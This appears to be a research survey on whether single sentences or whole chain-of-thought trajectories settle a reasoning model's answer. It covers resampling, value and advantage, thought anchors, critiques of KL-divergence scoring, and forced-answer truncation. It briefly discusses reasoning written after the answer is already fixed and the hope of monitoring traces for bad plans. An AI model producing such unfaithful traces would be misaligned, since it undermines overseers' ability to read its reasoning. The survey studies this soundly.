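# Do single sentences or whole trajectories carry the decisions in chain-of-thought reasoning?

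## What would it mean for one sentence to carry a decision?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long text, called a chain of thought or trace, before it answers. On a competition mathematics problem, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, calculates, expresses doubt about a result, returns to an earlier step, and eventually writes a final answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), on ten hard problems from the MATH dataset. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

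People read traces to find out why a model answered as it did, and safety researchers hope to catch bad plans in them. Both uses depend on where in the text the outcome is settled. If two or three sentences settle it, a reader can look for those sentences and a developer can try to change them. If the outcome builds up over a hundred sentences, there is no small set to find or change. And if the outcome was fixed before the first sentence, the text may have had little effect on it.

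A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token and randomly picks one according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore lead to different traces and sometimes to different answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is a poor basis for claims about causes because it is one sample from a distribution over possible traces. They instead keep the trace up to some sentence, discard the rest, and let the model write the rest again many times. The question plus the kept text is a prefix. One complete continuation from a prefix to a final answer is a rollout, and drawing many rollouts from the same prefix is resampling.

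Sentence boundaries are partly a convention. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) splits text at blank lines and at any full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or line break. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) splits only at blank lines, so one of its steps can contain several sentences. Bogdan and colleagues defend the sentence as a compromise because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps of reasoning. The choice can affect the result, because ten sentences with a small effect each will look like one decisive step if a study groups them into a paragraph.

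### Value and advantage

Choose an answer, and let Y be 1 if a finished trace ends in that answer and 0 if it does not. The value of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it ends in the chosen answer. With V₀ for the value of the bare question and Vᵢ for the value after the first i sentences,

Vᵢ = P(Y = 1 | question and sentences 1 to i).

When the trace is complete, after n sentences, nothing is left to chance and Vₙ is either 1 or 0. The advantage of a sentence is the change in value that comes with it:

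Aᵢ = Vᵢ − Vᵢ₋₁.

Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Du and colleagues applied them to traces. They write the advantage as Q(s, a) − V(s), where s is a prefix, a is the next step, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward after a follows s. The two formulas are equivalent because a prefix with one more step is also a prefix.

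Value can be measured as the chance of reaching the correct answer, or as the chance of reaching whatever answer the original trace gave, right or wrong. Du and colleagues call the second choice self-advantage. It is better for explaining why a model reached its answer.

Researchers can't read the value directly off a model, so they estimate it by counting how many rollouts reach the answer. If 20 of 50 rollouts started before a sentence reach the answer, and 35 of 50 started after it do, the estimated advantage is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Du and colleagues, working with small Qwen3 models on mathematics, draw 50 rollouts per step, and Bogdan and colleagues draw 100. Sampling noise in these estimates can make a flat curve appear to have turning points. The value also goes by several names. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) lists "potential", "correctness score" and "success probability" from earlier work, and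 other authors have added more.

### Three pictures

Plot the value against the position in the trace, and each view of how decisions come about has its own curve.

On the pivotal view, the curve is level except for jumps at one or two sentences. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, contains an early form of this idea. It defines "pivotal tokens" as tokens at which the success probability changes sharply. The search for them repeatedly halves the text until the change within each piece falls below a threshold or the piece is a single token. Many of the tokens it finds are choices that lead the model down a less promising route, rather than mistakes. A related idea is the "thought anchor", Bogdan and colleagues' name for a sentence with outsized influence on the rest of the trace.

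On the diffuse view, the curve rises gradually. Macar and colleagues describe a mechanism that would produce this shape. Writing a trace involves many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present a piece of information, or whether to go back over a calculation. Something that slightly biases each choice could lead the model to a particular answer without any one sentence standing out to a reader.

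If the decision came before the trace, the curve stays flat near 1, because the question alone makes the answer almost certain and no sentence can raise the curve much. The model may still need the text to reach that answer. For example, a model that always multiplies two long numbers correctly has a value of 1 from the start, but it may need every line of working to find the product. An answer "fixed in advance" may therefore be one already available inside the model, or only one the model was certain to find.

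Real curves vary more than the three views suggest, and Du and colleagues sort theirs into six shapes. "High throughout", "gradual climb" and "sudden climb" (where a single step covers at least half of the rise) correspond roughly to the three views. The other three are curves that dip and recover, curves that get high but end low, and curves that never get high. One model could show all six on different problems.

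### A fixed amount of movement

It might seem that the value curve could take any shape whatever. It cannot, so long as the model's own sampling produces the text.

Suppose the value is 0.6 and the model will continue with one of two sentences, each equally likely. After one of them 90% of rollouts reach the answer, after the other 30%. The average is 0.6, and it has to be, because the rollouts from the shorter prefix are the very same rollouts, sorted by how they begin. In general

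E[Vᵢ₊₁ | prefix up to i] = Vᵢ.

Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves in one line that the value is a martingale along a reasoning trace, under any fixed way of continuing the text. The expected advantage of the next sentence is therefore always zero, so a sentence can raise the value only if the model might have written something else that would have lowered it.

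A stronger constraint comes from squaring. The distance the value travels over a whole trace is the sum of the advantages,

Vₙ − V₀ = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ.

Square both sides and average over all the traces the model could write from this question. The right-hand side now has squares Aᵢ² and products AᵢAⱼ of two different advantages. The products average to zero, because whatever the earlier advantage was, the later one still has an expected value of zero. On the left, Vₙ equals Y, which is 1 with probability V₀ and 0 otherwise, so the average squared distance is the variance of a biased coin toss, V₀(1 − V₀). Hence

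E[A₁² + A₂² + … + Aₙ²] = V₀(1 − V₀).

Economists know this result from the study of rational belief. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that if a person updates beliefs correctly, the beliefs move on average by exactly as much as uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). The paper's example is the chance of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, which starts at 1/4. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4, and no uncertainty is left after the second toss.

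If the model answers a question in the chosen way half the time, V₀ = 0.5 and the expected total of the squared changes is 0.25. A single jump of 0.5, up to 1 or down to 0, accounts for all of it. So do 100 changes of 0.05 each, since 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25. The total is therefore the same under the pivotal and diffuse views, which differ only in how they divide it among the sentences. For a decision made in advance, the total is much smaller, about 0.02 when V₀ = 0.98.

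The 100 changes of 0.05 cannot all go in the same direction, because they would add up to 5 and the value can rise by only 0.5. A trace that reaches 1 has about 55 steps up and 45 down, so diffuse influence that accounts for the full expected sum of squared changes, 0.25, makes the value rise and fall irregularly. In a smooth climb of 100 steps of 0.005, the squared changes add up to only 0.0025, a hundredth of that average, so other traces would have to make up the difference. Suppose each sentence either raises the value by 0.005 or, roughly once in a hundred or more sentences, ruins the attempt and sends the value to 0. Half the traces then climb evenly to 1, and the other half climb for a while and collapse at a single sentence. Someone who studied only the successes would report diffuse influence, while someone who studied only the failures would report pivotal sentences, even though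 the same process produced both.

Squaring also gives large steps more weight. One jump of 0.3 contributes as much as 36 changes of 0.05, so one sentence can account for most of a trace's squared change even when the others account for much of its path. The identity holds for averages over many traces, and single traces can depart widely from it. By Augenblick and Rabin's bound, a forecast that starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of a total squared change above 5, which is twenty times the expected amount. A single plotted trace is weak evidence about how the total usually divides among sentences.

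The total also depends on which questions a researcher picks. Bogdan and colleagues took problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This puts V₀(1 − V₀) between about 0.19 and its maximum of 0.25, so there is always movement to explain. This selection also excludes the problems on which an early decision is most likely.

All of this holds only for the value. Many experiments plot a different quantity, the forced answer, which they get by cutting the trace off and making the model answer at once. Zhou and colleagues call the chance that the forced answer is correct the "commitment" and the chance that the eventual answer is correct the "verdict". The commitment can drift in a predictable direction. In the multiplication example, an answer forced halfway would nearly always be wrong and one forced at the end nearly always right, so the commitment climbs from 0 to 1 while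 the value stays at 1. Two traces can also have the same 50% chance of ending correctly even though a forced answer would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) defines the "commitment boundary" as the sentence at which confidence in the forced answer makes its largest jump. The value need not jump at the same sentence.

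### Why a rising curve proves little

Researchers often choose traces by how they end, for instance by keeping only the correct ones. The martingale property then fails, and the curve must rise on average.

Say the value is 0.5 and the next sentence takes it to 0.7 or to 0.3 with equal chance. Over all traces the average stays at 0.5. Among traces that go on to reach the answer, however, those that passed through 0.7 outnumber those that passed through 0.3 by seven to three, so the average in this group is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Selection alone produced the rise. By the same reasoning, for any prefix with a value above zero,

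E[Vᵢ₊₁ | prefix up to i, Y = 1] = Vᵢ + E[Aᵢ₊₁² | prefix up to i] / Vᵢ.

The upward drift is the expected squared advantage divided by the current value, so it is never negative. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves the general result that, averaged over the cases in which a hypothesis is true, a rational observer's probability for it never falls. In the paper's example, someone gives a 10% probability to a die being loaded. If it is loaded, one throw raises that probability to 10.064% on average, even though four times out of five the throw lowers it.

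Self-advantage has this selection built in. The target is the trace's own answer, so every curve ends at 1 and the advantages in each trace add up to 1 − V₀. A gentle average climb across such traces is consistent with the diffuse view, but also with the pivotal view if the jumps fall at different places in different traces. Learning more requires looking at individual steps, including traces regardless of how they end, or choosing starting points by the prefix alone. Zhou and colleagues took the last approach with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 problems. They selected 379 points at which the model held a correct answer, without looking at how the traces ended, and drew four fresh continuations from each.

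### Four ways for a sentence to matter

Even a perfectly measured advantage captures only one sense in which a step can matter. Du and colleagues illustrate this with Boolean expressions, which are formulas built from true and false. To evaluate "(true and false) or false", a trace might first work out that "true and false" is false, and then that "false or false" is false. The first step is logically necessary, and if the model had written "true" there, its final answer would probably have been wrong. But a competent model reaches the right answer in every rollout, so the value is 1 both before and after the step, and the advantage is zero. Du and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because the step contributes nothing to predicting the outcome. They reasonably distinguish predicting the outcome from being required for it.

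Advantage measures how much a sentence shifts the forecast, which can be tested by resampling from the prefixes just before and just after it. When a decision has only two outcomes, Macar and colleagues use the signed change in the rate of one answer. Bogdan and colleagues compare whole answer distributions using the KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. KL divergence can handle many possible answers at once, but it doesn't show the direction of the change, and Du and colleagues object that it can grow because probability has moved among answers other than the ones of interest. A sentence can also shift the forecast without being needed. If a plan to use coordinates raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9, half of the rollouts from just before the plan still reached the answer, perhaps by other plans.

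Whether the answer needs a sentence depends on what happens without it. Ordinary resampling does not settle this, because the model may write the same thing again. Bogdan and colleagues' counterfactual importance comes closer, because it keeps only rollouts in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and the model continues from there. In the Boolean case, however, a reliable model hardly ever writes anything different, so almost no rollouts are left to count. The original sentence's content can also return later in the trace, so Macar and colleagues use a stricter version that keeps only rollouts in which it never does.

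The blunter test is to delete the sentence from the finished text and ask the model for an answer. Nikankin and colleagues prefer deletion to substitution because a replacement adds content of its own, and many replacements at once make it hard to tell what caused a change. But deletion leaves gaps in the text. Macar and colleagues call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point and off-policy if not, and a trace with missing sentences may well be off-policy. A wrong answer after a deletion could therefore result from the lost content or from the unnatural gap.

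Some sentences may be enough for the answer whether or not it needs them. A trace that solves a problem twice, once by algebra and once by listing cases, contains two sets of sentences that each suffice and neither of which is necessary. Truncation with a forced answer tests sufficiency for a prefix: if the model already gives the final answer when cut off at sentence 40, the first 40 sentences were enough. It does not follow that sentence 40 was enough by itself. For sentences scattered through a trace, Nikankin and colleagues keep a subset, append a phrase that calls for an answer, sample five completions, and define sufficiency as the share that are correct:

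Sufficiency(T) = (number of correct completions from subset T) / 5.

They require at least 0.8. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) defines a similar notion, the "minimal core", as a smallest set of steps that preserves the model's prediction. Sufficiency alone is too weak a test, because the sentence "The answer is 12" trivially suffices for the answer 12. Nikankin and colleagues therefore remove sentences that state the answer and require the remaining text to be reasonably probable given the question.

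In the last sense, a sentence carries a decision when later text makes use of it. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, and attention gives each earlier token a numerical weight. Bogdan and colleagues average these weights over pairs of sentences to find sentences that receive a lot of attention from much later ones. A high weight shows where information could flow, but they note that it need not be a causal link. So they also block all attention to one sentence and measure by KL divergence how much the predictions for each later token change. This picks out direct effects on the wording of later sentences, assuming the blocked model still behaves more or less normally. In the Boolean trace, blocking the step before "false or false" should have a large effect, even though that step has an advantage of zero, because the line takes its first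 "false" from it.

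## Does the answer change when the model rewrites a trace from one sentence onward?

An early version of the resampling experiment worked on single tokens. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) asked whether replacing one token with another likely one can change a text's answer. They called tokens where this happens forking tokens, and looked for them in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model older than the reasoning models, which they prompted to work step by step.

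Bigelow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write one answer to each question. At every position in that answer, they took up to ten of the most probable tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and drew 30 completions from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They then averaged over the tokens, weighting each by its probability, to get a distribution of final answers at every position. Analysing each original answer used about a million tokens and cost about two dollars, so they kept to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

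To decide which movements in these distributions were sudden, they then measured how far the distribution at each position was from the one at the start, and fitted a change-point model to the resulting series. The model cuts the series into segments, fits a separate straight line to each, and estimates how many cuts the data support. They counted an answer as having a change point if at least one cut was more than nine times as probable as none.

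| Task | What the model has to do | Answers with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Answer a simple yes-or-no puzzle | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k | Solve a school word problem | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA | Solve a multiple-choice word problem | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question by chaining facts | 32% | 0.26 |
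| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | 43% | 0.13 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

In every task except LastLetter, most answers had no change point. The model usually stayed confident in one outcome throughout. The samples are too small to rank tasks with similar results, such as GSM8k and MMLU, where the counts were 8 and 13 questions.

Some of the change points that did occur were large. One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome, at roughly 40%, until the 34th token. There the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year, and from then on nearly every completion ended with her. Had it written "Robin" there, the distribution would have shifted toward Tunney instead. The model made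 a second false statement a little later, about a film Mia Sara was not in, but the answer no longer depended on it.

Other forks were harder to interpret. In an MMLU physics problem, the model wrote a formula that evaluates to 8.9 but then stated the result as 9.8. The outcome stayed uncertain until that last number, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. In a GSM8k problem, the outcome depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an inessential detail, a choice that a person reading for the important steps would overlook.

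The survival rate in the table is the estimated chance of getting through the whole answer without picking a token that shifts the distribution of outcomes by more than a set distance. With two possible answers, that distance is a shift of about 42 percentage points. CoinFlip had a survival rate of only 0.20, even though it had no change points. A model that was certain of its answer throughout could not be so likely to change it, because an answer's probability before a token is the average of its probabilities after each possible token, and tokens that led to a different answer would lower that average. The model may instead have started uncertain and grown steadily more confident, which could explain both results because the change-point model fits a steady slope without adding a change point. Sampling noise could also explain the low survival rate. Bigelow and colleagues sampled completions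 from the model, which already favors probable ones, and then weighted each by its probability again, so a few very probable completions can outweigh the rest of the 30. This should affect change-point detection less because it pools many positions.

GPT-3.5 tended to build on a false statement once it had made one, whereas reasoning models often backtrack. Bogdan and Macar (2025) report in *How does your work differ from Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that on hard MMLU questions, a reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B wrote about ten times as many sentences as the base model prompted to think step by step. They suspect that a base model is less likely to backtrack after a mistake. If they are right, many tokens that decide GPT-3.5's answer would have little effect in a reasoning model, because it would correct the mistakes they introduce.

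### A hundred rewrites for every sentence

*Thought Anchors* applied the experiment to reasoning models and to whole sentences. For each of their ten MATH problems, Bogdan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect trace from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and draw 100 rollouts. Record their final answers.
2. Keep the trace up to the point just before the sentence, and draw another 100. Each of these begins with a replacement sentence of the model's own.
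3. Compare each replacement with the original, and discard the rollouts whose replacement has nearly the same meaning.
4. Measure how far the answers in the remaining rollouts depart from the answers in the first set.

Rollouts that keep one sentence also replace the next, so each position needs only one batch. A 144-sentence trace still takes about 14,400 rollouts, and the 20 traces together take nearly 290,000.

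For the third step, a small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for sentences with similar content. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them and equals 1 when they point the same way. Bogdan and colleagues count a replacement as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median over all pairs in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different.

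Write P₊(a) for the share of rollouts that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and P₋(a) for the share when a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two:

D(P₋ ‖ P₊) = Σ P₋(a) × ln( P₋(a) / P₊(a) ),

with the sum running over all final answers. It is zero if the replacement makes no difference to the answers. An answer that turns up only in the rollouts with a replacement would make the sum infinite, so in practice zero counts need a small correction.

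To find out what kinds of sentence score highly, Bogdan and colleagues also had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function. The largest category was active computation (algebra and arithmetic), with 32.7% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval (recalling a formula or a detail of the problem), with 20.1%. Plan generation made up 15.5% and uncertainty management (expressing doubt or going back on an earlier step) made up 14.0%. The other four categories were setting up the problem, consolidating results, checking earlier work and stating the final answer.

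### Why calculation loses its lead

The ranking of these categories depends on the method. Calculation sentences have the largest effect with forced answers, but with resampling, plan generation and uncertainty management rank above active computation and fact retrieval. Bogdan and colleagues found the same order when they repeated the resampling on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same ten problems and again ten correct and ten incorrect traces. Both models learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, which may partly explain why their results agree.

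Forced answers and rollouts credit different steps. A model that has just decided to convert a number to decimal does not yet have the decimal value, so an answer forced at that point will be a guess. Forced answers become reliable only after the last line of arithmetic, so this method credits the arithmetic. In a rollout, the model can carry out its plan. If it nearly always does the arithmetic correctly, accuracy across rollouts rises as soon as it adopts the plan, and the arithmetic adds little. Bogdan and Macar write in their post that a sentence may initiate the computations behind an answer without performing them itself.

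Replacements also differ between categories. When the model rewrites a calculation, it usually writes another calculation, often with much the same content, because the preceding text limits what can come next. It more often replaces a plan with a different kind of sentence, so losing a plan can mean losing a whole approach. The model may also redo a lost calculation later in the trace, which is why Macar and colleagues measured how many rewrites it takes to keep a sentence's content from reappearing.

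A sentence's position in the trace makes the scores harder to compare. Uncertainty about the answer falls on average as a trace goes on, so a late sentence has less room to change the answer. Sentences that state the final answer come about nine-tenths of the way through and score lowest. Self-checking sentences also score low, perhaps partly because most of them come in the second half.

### How many bits does 66666 need?

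One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has in base 2. The correct answer is 19. Five base-16 digits at four bits each would give 20, but the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero is not normally counted.

Bogdan and colleagues number the trace's sentences from 0. The model starts with the shortcut, using the four-bit rule to get 20 at sentence 8. It then considers whether the rule always holds and settles on 20 at sentence 11. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes to calculate the number's decimal value and work out how many bits that value requires.

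The rollouts had not improved by sentence 12, although it looks like the better candidate for a turning point. In that sentence the model mentions both the mistake and the fix, because it decides to check its answer by converting the number, or at least by looking for a leading zero that could change the result.

Five of the sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 help to explain this. Three led to a wrong answer, even though one of them begins by writing the first digit as 0110, which includes the overlooked zero. The other two led to the correct answer. Both set out to convert the number, one of them explicitly to decimal, and the first of the two is close in meaning to the original sentence. Converting to decimal seems to have mattered more than the exact sentence, since the model could begin the conversion in several wordings.

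By this route, the model gets 419,430 at sentence 33. That number lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the model arrives at 19 bits at sentence 41. It then identifies the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, repeats the whole calculation, and suggests at sentence 66 that leading zeros do not count. At sentence 68 it returns to 20. The rollouts settle only after sentence 73, and all of those from later points end in 19.

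Sentence 13 changed the answer more than any other sentence, but the model was still going back and forth sixty sentences later, and the answer became certain only after later checks. Bogdan and Macar therefore overstate its effect when they write that it determines the contents of everything after it. Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 does not reveal the sentence's effect at all, because the model had decided to calculate the decimal value but had not yet done so.

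### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues count how often a sentence similar to the later one appears in rollouts that keep the earlier sentence, then subtract how often it appears in rollouts that replace the earlier one. A positive difference means the earlier sentence makes the later one more likely.

In one worked example, the problem asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In a trace that ended in the wrong answer, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the chance of a sentence that began the count of 4s. A much later remark that the result seemed "quite a large difference" raised the chance of several subsequent checks by 0.25 to 0.32. Some sentences made others less likely. For example, adding up the 4s to get 187 lowered the chance of a later recheck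 of the hundreds place by 0.22.

A sentence can strongly affect what the model writes next without correcting its answer. The correct total of 4s is 188, but the model counted 48 in the units place instead of 49, so it got a difference of 89 instead of 90. Rechecking the hundreds place raised the probability that it would also check the tens place by 0.43, but its counts for both places were already right.

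The current version of *Thought Anchors* also reports that causal links between sentences help to predict how difficult a problem is, and how far reasoning in different question domains is sequential or diffuse. Reasoning is sequential when each sentence builds mainly on those just before it, and diffuse when the links spread more widely. The answer of a sequential trace could still depend on either many small shifts in value or a single large one.

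There is little evidence outside mathematics. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* adapted the *Thought Anchors* code to legal reasoning, counting a sentence as important if resampling it flips the verdict between guilty and innocent. Planning sentences may matter less there than in mathematics, where choosing a method is a large part of the work, but this is still an open question. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* estimates how each part of a trace changes the probability of later text. Across five datasets, it finds notable differences between domains and also between its four reasoning models, so a difference seen in one model may not be due to the domain.

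Measured links between steps may also partly reflect how close together the steps are. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tested the links that *Thought Anchors* obtains by blocking attention, using the model QwQ-32B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. These links predicted which steps build on which in the text no better than picking the nearest steps did.

### Is KL divergence the right measure?

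Du and colleagues raise three objections to measuring importance by KL divergence. The first is that the score doesn't show whether a sentence makes a correct answer more or less likely. Suppose a sentence's replacements lead to the correct answer half the time. The sentence's importance is 0.22 whether keeping it raises that rate to 80% or lowers it to 20%. A list of the most important sentences can therefore include both those that raise accuracy the most and those that lower it the most. In the base-16 example, Bogdan and colleagues address this by plotting the share of correct answers alongside the score, and the rise at sentence 13 is visible only in that plot.

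Their second objection is that the KL divergence also counts shifts among irrelevant answers. Suppose the model reaches the correct answer 40% of the time with or without the sentence, and otherwise gives one of two wrong answers. The wrong answers have probabilities of 10% and 50% with the sentence, and 50% and 10% without it. The KL divergence is 0.64, nearly three times the score in the previous example, although the chance of a correct answer is unchanged. Whether this is a fault depends on the question, since someone who wants to know why a model gave one wrong answer and not another should care about that shift. Du and colleagues' self-advantage would also register the shift, as a positive or negative value, because it tracks the trace's own answer.

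KL divergence also grows faster than the change in probability, which matters when deciding whether influence is pivotal or diffuse. Moving the chance of one answer from 50% to 60% gives a score of 0.02, and moving it from 50% to 90% gives 0.51, so a shift four times as large gets about 25 times the score. On a plot of KL scores, a few sentences will stand far above the rest even if the others together account for much of the movement in the value. High peaks in counterfactual importance therefore show that some sentences matter a great deal, but they are a poor guide to how much the remaining hundred or so contribute.

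The third objection concerns noise. When the text leaves the model little choice, few replacements differ in meaning, and the score rests on a handful of rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn about cases with fewer than ten. The error also leans one way. KL divergence is never negative, so chance differences between two samples can only push it up from zero. If the sentence in fact makes no difference, and n rollouts with a replacement meet m rollouts without one, the average score is roughly

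(K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m),

where K is the number of possible answers. With two answers, 100 rollouts that keep the sentence and 50 that replace it, this comes to about 0.015. With only 8 that replace it, it is about 0.07, more than three times the score of a real shift from 50% to 60%.

This noise does not explain why planning sentences score higher than calculations. Calculations have fewer replacements that differ in meaning, so the noise should inflate their scores the most, but they still rank lower. The similarity filter, however, may lower their scores. Embeddings reflect the general content of a sentence, so a calculation with one wrong digit has an embedding close to that of the correct version. The filter would then discard it as having the same meaning, even though such an error is the most obvious way for a calculation to change the answer.

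Du and colleagues found a different ranking when they measured self-advantage directly. They looked for steps that changed the value by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence, in Qwen3-1.7B's answers to problems from GSM8K and two years of AIME. In correct responses with thinking mode on, these steps were most often active computation and uncertainty management. In incorrect responses, with thinking mode on or off, they were most often statements of the final answer, the category that scored lowest in *Thought Anchors*. Du and colleagues suggest that the non-thinking model often invents a wrong answer at the very end, much as GPT-3.5 did when it wrote 9.8 after a formula that gives 8.9.

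Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Qwen3-1.7B has about an eighth as many parameters as the 14B model and presumably makes more arithmetic mistakes. Du and colleagues' steps can also contain several sentences, so a calculation step may include the sentence that planned it. Finally, Du and colleagues report how often a category produces a large change, whereas Bogdan and colleagues average the scores of all its sentences. Uncertainty management ranks high in the correct responses under both measures, so it is the better-supported half of the *Thought Anchors* result.

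### The choice of problems

Bogdan and colleagues preferred problems that their model solves about half the time, which makes important sentences easier to find. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, on 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, with ten responses per problem. On the AIME problems, nearly every response had at least one step that changed the value substantially. A smaller share did on GSM8K and MATH500, which are easier for these models. Bogdan and colleagues also drew on the MATH dataset, but they left out the problems their model nearly always solves, which excluded many of the traces in which no sentence would have mattered much.

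The selection of problems may also favour planning. In the base-16 problem, a quick rule fails and a longer calculation works. A model that sometimes takes one approach and sometimes the other will succeed on only some attempts, and the sentence in which it chooses will score highly. On a problem where every approach works, or none does, the same choice would barely affect the answer. Problems with an intermediate success rate are therefore more likely to involve a choice of method that affects the answer, though a model can also fail half the time through careless counting, as it did with the 488 pages.

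Taking one correct and one incorrect trace per problem has a milder effect. This equal mix matches the model's usual success rate on problems it solves half the time, but it doubles the share of correct traces on problems it solves a quarter of the time.

The more serious limit is the small number of problems. The 20 traces contain nearly 2,900 sentences but cover only ten problems, and sentences from the same trace usually share an approach. The second model worked on the same ten problems. This is enough to show that single sentences can change an answer substantially, but it gives little basis for estimating how often they do so across the much wider range of questions people ask reasoning models.

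## Do models settle on an answer suddenly or gradually?

In truncation, a researcher cuts the trace after each sentence, closes the reasoning, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer and its probability. The researcher also forces an answer before any reasoning, as a starting point. A plot of confidence against position then shows whether the model moves to its final answer in one step or in many. For a trace of 144 sentences, truncation takes 145 short answers, while resampling takes about 14,400 rollouts.

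Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this test as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to detect reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is fixed. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predates reasoning models, and drew 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On the algebra word problems of AQuA, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the forced answer seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second for reliance on the reasoning, yet reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point.

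Those chains averaged four sentences, which is too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. Later work applied the test to the much longer traces of reasoning models. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), for instance, records a forced answer after every step. It also records one before the first step, which can reveal a decision made before the trace begins.

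### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues ran the test on three open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. After each sentence they took the model's single most probable answer and measured confidence by the probability of that answer's first token. With pᵢ for the confidence after i of the n sentences, the rise at sentence i and the commitment boundary i* are

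Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

i* = arg max Δᵢ, for i from 1 to n.

Over 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces, the largest rise in confidence was 4.6 times the second largest at the median (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9), which suggests that the model settles on an answer suddenly. The size of the rise matters because every trace has a largest rise, even one whose confidence climbs almost evenly, so finding a boundary isn't enough to show suddenness. In the model's MATH-500 traces, confidence also clustered near its starting and final levels, whereas a gradual climb would have left many sentences in between.

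The ratio alone would allow many small steps to contribute much of the rise in confidence. If confidence rises by 0.90 in total, the largest step could be 0.46, the second largest 0.10, and dozens of small steps could make up the remaining 0.34. The ratio would be 4.6, but the largest step would account for only about half of the rise. A single dominant step describes these traces better because of the clustering at the two ends.

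The boundary's position depends mainly on the model family. For gemma-4-26B-A4B-it it often came after 13–23% of the tokens in the trace, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. In all the traces that Scalena and colleagues analysed, confidence then stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels. They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without changing it.

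Before the boundary, many traces pass through other answers. Scalena and colleagues count a "mid-guess" when confidence is above the midpoint but the forced answer differs from the final one. For gpt-oss-20b, 41% of 4,366 traces on MATH-500 and 65% of 626 traces on GPQA-Diamond had at least one mid-guess. Separate traces of the same MATH-500 problem shared most of their mid-guesses, so these guesses probably come more from the problem than from random variation in the text. A sharp final jump can therefore follow several earlier changes of answer.

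*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* also defines pᵢ in two different ways. The main text treats it as the model's confidence in whichever answer it prefers at that point, and an appendix treats it as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the first definition, the largest rise in pᵢ could come from an intermediate guess that the model later drops. This was not a problem in the AIME traces that Scalena and colleagues used for a further test, because the text up to the boundary always reproduced the final answer.

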